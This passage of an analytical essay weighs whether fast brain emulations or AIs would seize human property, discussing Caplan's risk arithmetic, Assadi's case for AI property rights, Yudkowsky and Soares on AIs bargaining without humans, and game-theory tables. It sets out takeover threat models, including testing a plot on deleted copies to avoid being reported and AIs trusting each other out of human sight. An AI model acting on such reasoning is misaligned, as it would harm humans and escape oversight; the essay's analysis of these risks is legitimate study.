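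A 40 per cent risk leaves humans more likely than not to get through the year, and the 0.5 per cent was the risk of losing their property, which they might survive. With 40 generations a year, the risk passes 50 per cent only after about three and a half years. Over the two years that Hanson's era might last, it is 33 per cent. That would still be an appalling risk, but there is no evidence for the 0.5 per cent, which Caplan chose only to illustrate how small risks add up.

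The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, but Caplan expects it to grow as emulations lose touch with humans. If it rose steadily from 0.5 per cent in the first generation to about 2.5 per cent in the fortieth, the total risk for the year would be 45 per cent instead of 18.

The other assumption, that each generation's risk is independent of the last, probably makes the total too high. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that emulations are hostile, in which case each generation has a 5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and a 90 per cent chance that they would never seize it. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 per cent, but the total over 40 generations is only about 9 per cent and can never exceed 10. A long peace would then be good evidence that emulations would never seize human property.

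Some of the danger may also depend on calendar time. If emulations turned on humans because of a new tax or a court ruling, the risk would depend on how often humans passed taxes and issued rulings, and humans would not do this more often just because emulations thought faster. But a political movement among emulations could grow for what they experienced as eleven months while humans slept for one night.

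### Why smart people don't take over

Hanson has also complained that people who fear AI "other" it, meaning they assume the worst of AIs because AIs are different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examined this complaint in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* and thought that Hanson relied too much on laws and social pressure, which might not restrain AIs once they had most of the hard power.

Matthew Barnett replied in a comment under Carlsmith's essay that Hanson was also arguing that AIs would not naturally unite against humans. Barnett compared AIs to smart people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but don't unite because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. He expected future struggles for power to divide people and AIs along lines other than human versus AI.

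Barnett added that plotting a takeover would be about as hard for AIs as it is for humans, since anyone who heard of the plan might report it, and that an AI trained to catch other AIs deceiving humans would have no strong reason to change sides. Another commenter, Nick K., objected that this seemed to assume AIs were reliably well disposed to humans. If they were not, AIs might fail to unite and humans might still be no better off.

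The comparison with smart people offers only limited reassurance that emulations wouldn't act as one bloc. Smart people have different interests, but most of them also have parents, spouses, children and colleagues who aren't especially smart. No clear line separates them from others, and no law treats them differently. So we can't tell whether they fail to unite because they disagree with each other or because they are tied to everyone else. Emulations might disagree just as much but be clearly distinct from biological humans and have few ties to them.

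Barnett's point about secrecy applies to emulations, but copying weakens it. Suppose a plotter approaches 100 different people, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that at least one reports it is 63 per cent. If the plotter instead approaches 100 fresh copies of one emulation in the same way, they will probably all react alike, and the chance stays close to 1 per cent. A plotter with a private machine could also tell one copy about the plan, see how it reacted and then delete it. The police could likewise copy a suspect and question the copy.

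### Fear of being next

Emulations that felt no loyalty to humans might still leave human property alone out of self-interest. Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, makes this argument about AIs in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything not owned by the federal government is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. Assadi said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and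 factories after 1917 (though a civil war was under way at the time).

Property is a convention that works because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, and Assadi thinks that robbing even idle landlords would damage that expectation. The argument doesn't require humans to be useful or AIs to like them.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that AIs could draw an obvious line by taking only from those who produce nothing, so a working AI would have little to fear. Assadi answered that newer AIs would eventually make today's obsolete, and an obsolete AI with savings would be in the same position as the humans. AIs might also want to retire, but Assadi didn't want to rely on this because nobody knows whether they would.

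This part of the argument is stronger for emulations than for AI in general, because emulations retire in Hanson's scenario. An emulation that voted to take property from the idle would put its own savings at risk.

Assadi also warns that denying AIs rights would unite them. Slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people regardless of what those people had done, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. An emulation would presumably resent being owned at least as much as an AI would, since it would remember being free.

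Assadi put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Much of this risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a closely coordinated group, would quickly outgrow the rest of the economy and no longer need anybody's trust.

### A bargain that leaves humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think AI smarter than humans would probably kill everyone, reject this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that two AIs could agree to respect each other's property but not anyone else's. Neither would distrust the other for robbing humans, just as nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from his hens.

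Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control over all the big decisions. We can't predict when or how the humans would take over, but we can be fairly sure that they would. The two authors expect the same instability in a world where humans own most things but AIs are far more capable.

They also think AIs could trust each other in ways that humans couldn't take part in. Two AIs might read each other's minds to check for dishonesty, or build a third AI that both trusted to look after their interests. Humans couldn't rely on these methods because they couldn't tell an honest design from one made to cheat them.

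Much of this depends on AIs being far more intelligent than humans, which emulations would not be at first. An emulated lawyer would be as clever as the lawyer she was copied from. She would know that humans understand contracts, and she might have signed a few with them. Assadi points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, although he couldn't understand its contracts or software. The relationship between an emulation and a human would be more like the one between Amazon and the ice cream seller than the one between a farmer and a hen.

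Emulations would also find it harder to prove that they were honest. People could make an emulation without understanding how its brain worked, so reading its brain might reveal little about its intentions. Two clans would also struggle to design a mind that both trusted, but they could copy a judge whom both already trusted, or test each other's copies in staged situations. Humans could help choose the judge, but after one calendar year she would have lived through a thousand years, and they would have trouble checking how she had changed.

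The reply's argument about speed applies best to emulations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fast AIs to see humans as little more than statues. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would see them that way too, even if its intelligence were ordinary.

People have also kept property secure among themselves while taking it from others. In the 1830s the United States expelled the Cherokee from their land in Georgia, while white settlers' titles to other land remained secure. Assadi thinks the expulsion was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and made later wars more costly. But the United States did it anyway, and the settlers who got the land benefited.

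So the fear of being next probably protects humans only where their property is hard to attack without disturbing everyone else's. This depends on how far emulations and humans share firms, courts and ownership records.

### If mixed firms and shared ownership last

Suppose a city requires large firms to give humans real jobs and to pay emulations partly in shares. Eventually, emulations and humans each own half of all property, and the same courts and share register serve both groups.

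One fast clan then proposes to confiscate every share that belongs to a human. If the seizure did no damage, it would double the emulations' wealth. But they would end up poorer if it destroyed more than half of all wealth, and an emulation with shares would have to wonder whether she would keep them after half the owners had just lost theirs. Slow emulations who work beside humans would hear of the plan and could warn them. Even emulations who disliked humans would have a good reason to vote against it.

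But somebody has to pay for this course of events. A firm that keeps humans in jobs that emulations could do better gives up profit to help keep the peace, while a rival without humans gets the same peace for free. On AXRP, Assadi described a similar problem in Virginia after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831. Someone in the debate that followed compared keeping slaves to farming tigers, which might be profitable for the farmer but endangered all the neighbours. Firms that cut their ties to humans could likewise make money while everyone else bore much of the risk.

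The city could enforce its rule by law, but business might move to a city without such a rule. The jobs that humans could keep most easily would also do little to link them to emulations. Hanson expects the main ones to be services to other humans, and a human barber with human customers wouldn't deal with emulations at work.

### If humans retire and emulations live apart

In the second scenario, nobody imposes any requirements, and firms stop employing humans within a few years. The division between employers then no longer cuts across the division between humans and emulations.

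Fast emulations gather in a few places because distance delays their communication. A signal through optical fibre takes about a thousandth of a second to reach a computer 100 kilometres away and return. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, that feels like a second, which is long enough to make conversation awkward. A round trip to the far side of the world feels like more than three minutes. Emulations who work together therefore want to be in the same city, and humans have little reason to live there.

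Next, emulations stop using human courts. If a human judge takes a month to settle a dispute over rent, the emulations involved wait what feels like 83 years. So they set up their own courts, which run at their speed and record their contracts and savings. They may do this only to save time, but it removes the first of Hanson's two conditions. An emulation's savings no longer depend on the courts that protect human landlords, so an attack on those landlords threatens her less.

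Humans own 90 per cent of all property at this point, including most of the machines that emulations rent. By seizing it, emulations could own ten times as much as before, and they would come out ahead unless the seizure destroyed more than 90 per cent of all property's value. Even a collapse of 80 per cent, like the fall in Soviet industrial output, would leave them with twice what they had. A collapse that large would deter them only if they already owned more than a fifth of all property.

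These figures are calculated as if emulations shared their wealth. An emulation that rents and has no savings has no property to lose, although in an economic crash it could lose the wages that keep it running.

The emulations in this second course might be at least as divided as those in the first. Their clans could hate one another, but no clan would lose a human member by voting for the seizure. The fact that so many divisions line up might itself add something to their hostility, but judging by the American surveys, rent and separate courts would probably matter more.

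The danger might shrink over time. Hanson expects humans to own a falling share of all wealth. If they owned only 5 per cent, any seizure that destroyed more than 5 per cent of the total would leave emulations worse off. Humans would be in most danger early on, when they owned nearly everything and emulations already greatly outnumbered them. But emulations would also remember human life best then and have the most human friends.

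### Would rivalry among emulations protect humans?

Rival emulations might protect humans to keep each other from taking what humans own. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in the colonial era partly because Britain and France each preferred having a weak neutral country on its border to having the other empire there. Two strong clans of emulations might both prefer that a human own a city's power station for the same reason. But Siam still had to give up a good deal of territory to both empires, so rivalry between emulations might protect only some of what humans own.

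Africa fared much worse. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without any African government taking part. Each power hurried to claim land because a rival could take whatever it left.

The same pressure could act on emulations. Suppose two clans, A and B, each decide whether to seize machines that belong to humans. In this table, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

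| | B leaves the machines alone | B seizes machines |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the machines alone** | 30, 30 | −20, 100 |
| **A seizes machines** | 100, −20 | 10, 10 |

If both clans leave the machines alone, each gains 30 by trading with humans. If only one clan seizes them, it gets 100 and can run many more copies of itself, which leaves its rival worse off. If both seize them, they waste most of the gains fighting over the machines. Each clan does better by seizing the machines whether or not the other does, so both seize them and get 10 each, although both would have preferred 30.

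Now suppose that if one clan seized the machines alone, the other would help the humans punish it, leaving the first clan with a gain of only 20. Neither clan then has a reason to strike first if it trusts the other to hold back. But if it expects the other to seize machines anyway, it still does better by joining in. The rivalry that drove both clans to rob humans can therefore protect humans if each clan believes the other would defend them.

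Assadi hopes that AIs would police one another in this way, to protect the property system they all used. Filan worried about a chain reaction, in which each AI had perhaps a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property and the first seizure made the next more tempting. Caplan's argument about generations uses the same arithmetic. If each faction had that chance in a given year, independently of the rest, there would be a 10 per cent risk of at least one seizure with 20 factions, and a 39 per cent risk with 100. But with more factions, each would be weaker and easier for the others to stop.

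Humans could also suffer from a war between emulations that had nothing to do with them. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that having several powerful AI systems creates a risk that they will catastrophically fail to reach a bargain, and that this risk would remain even if each system shared its owners' goals. Emulations would have human goals from the start, but such goals have not stopped humans from fighting many wars. Two emulation clans fighting over a city's electricity might cut off the supply to humans without meaning to harm them.

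Humans might offer to help one side, but they would have to act quickly. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed could fight what felt to them like a four-year war in 35 hours, before most parliaments had met. To be useful allies, humans would need to promise help in advance or appoint fast emulations to negotiate for them. But an emulation appointed for ten days would serve for what felt like 27 years, dealing almost entirely with other emulations.
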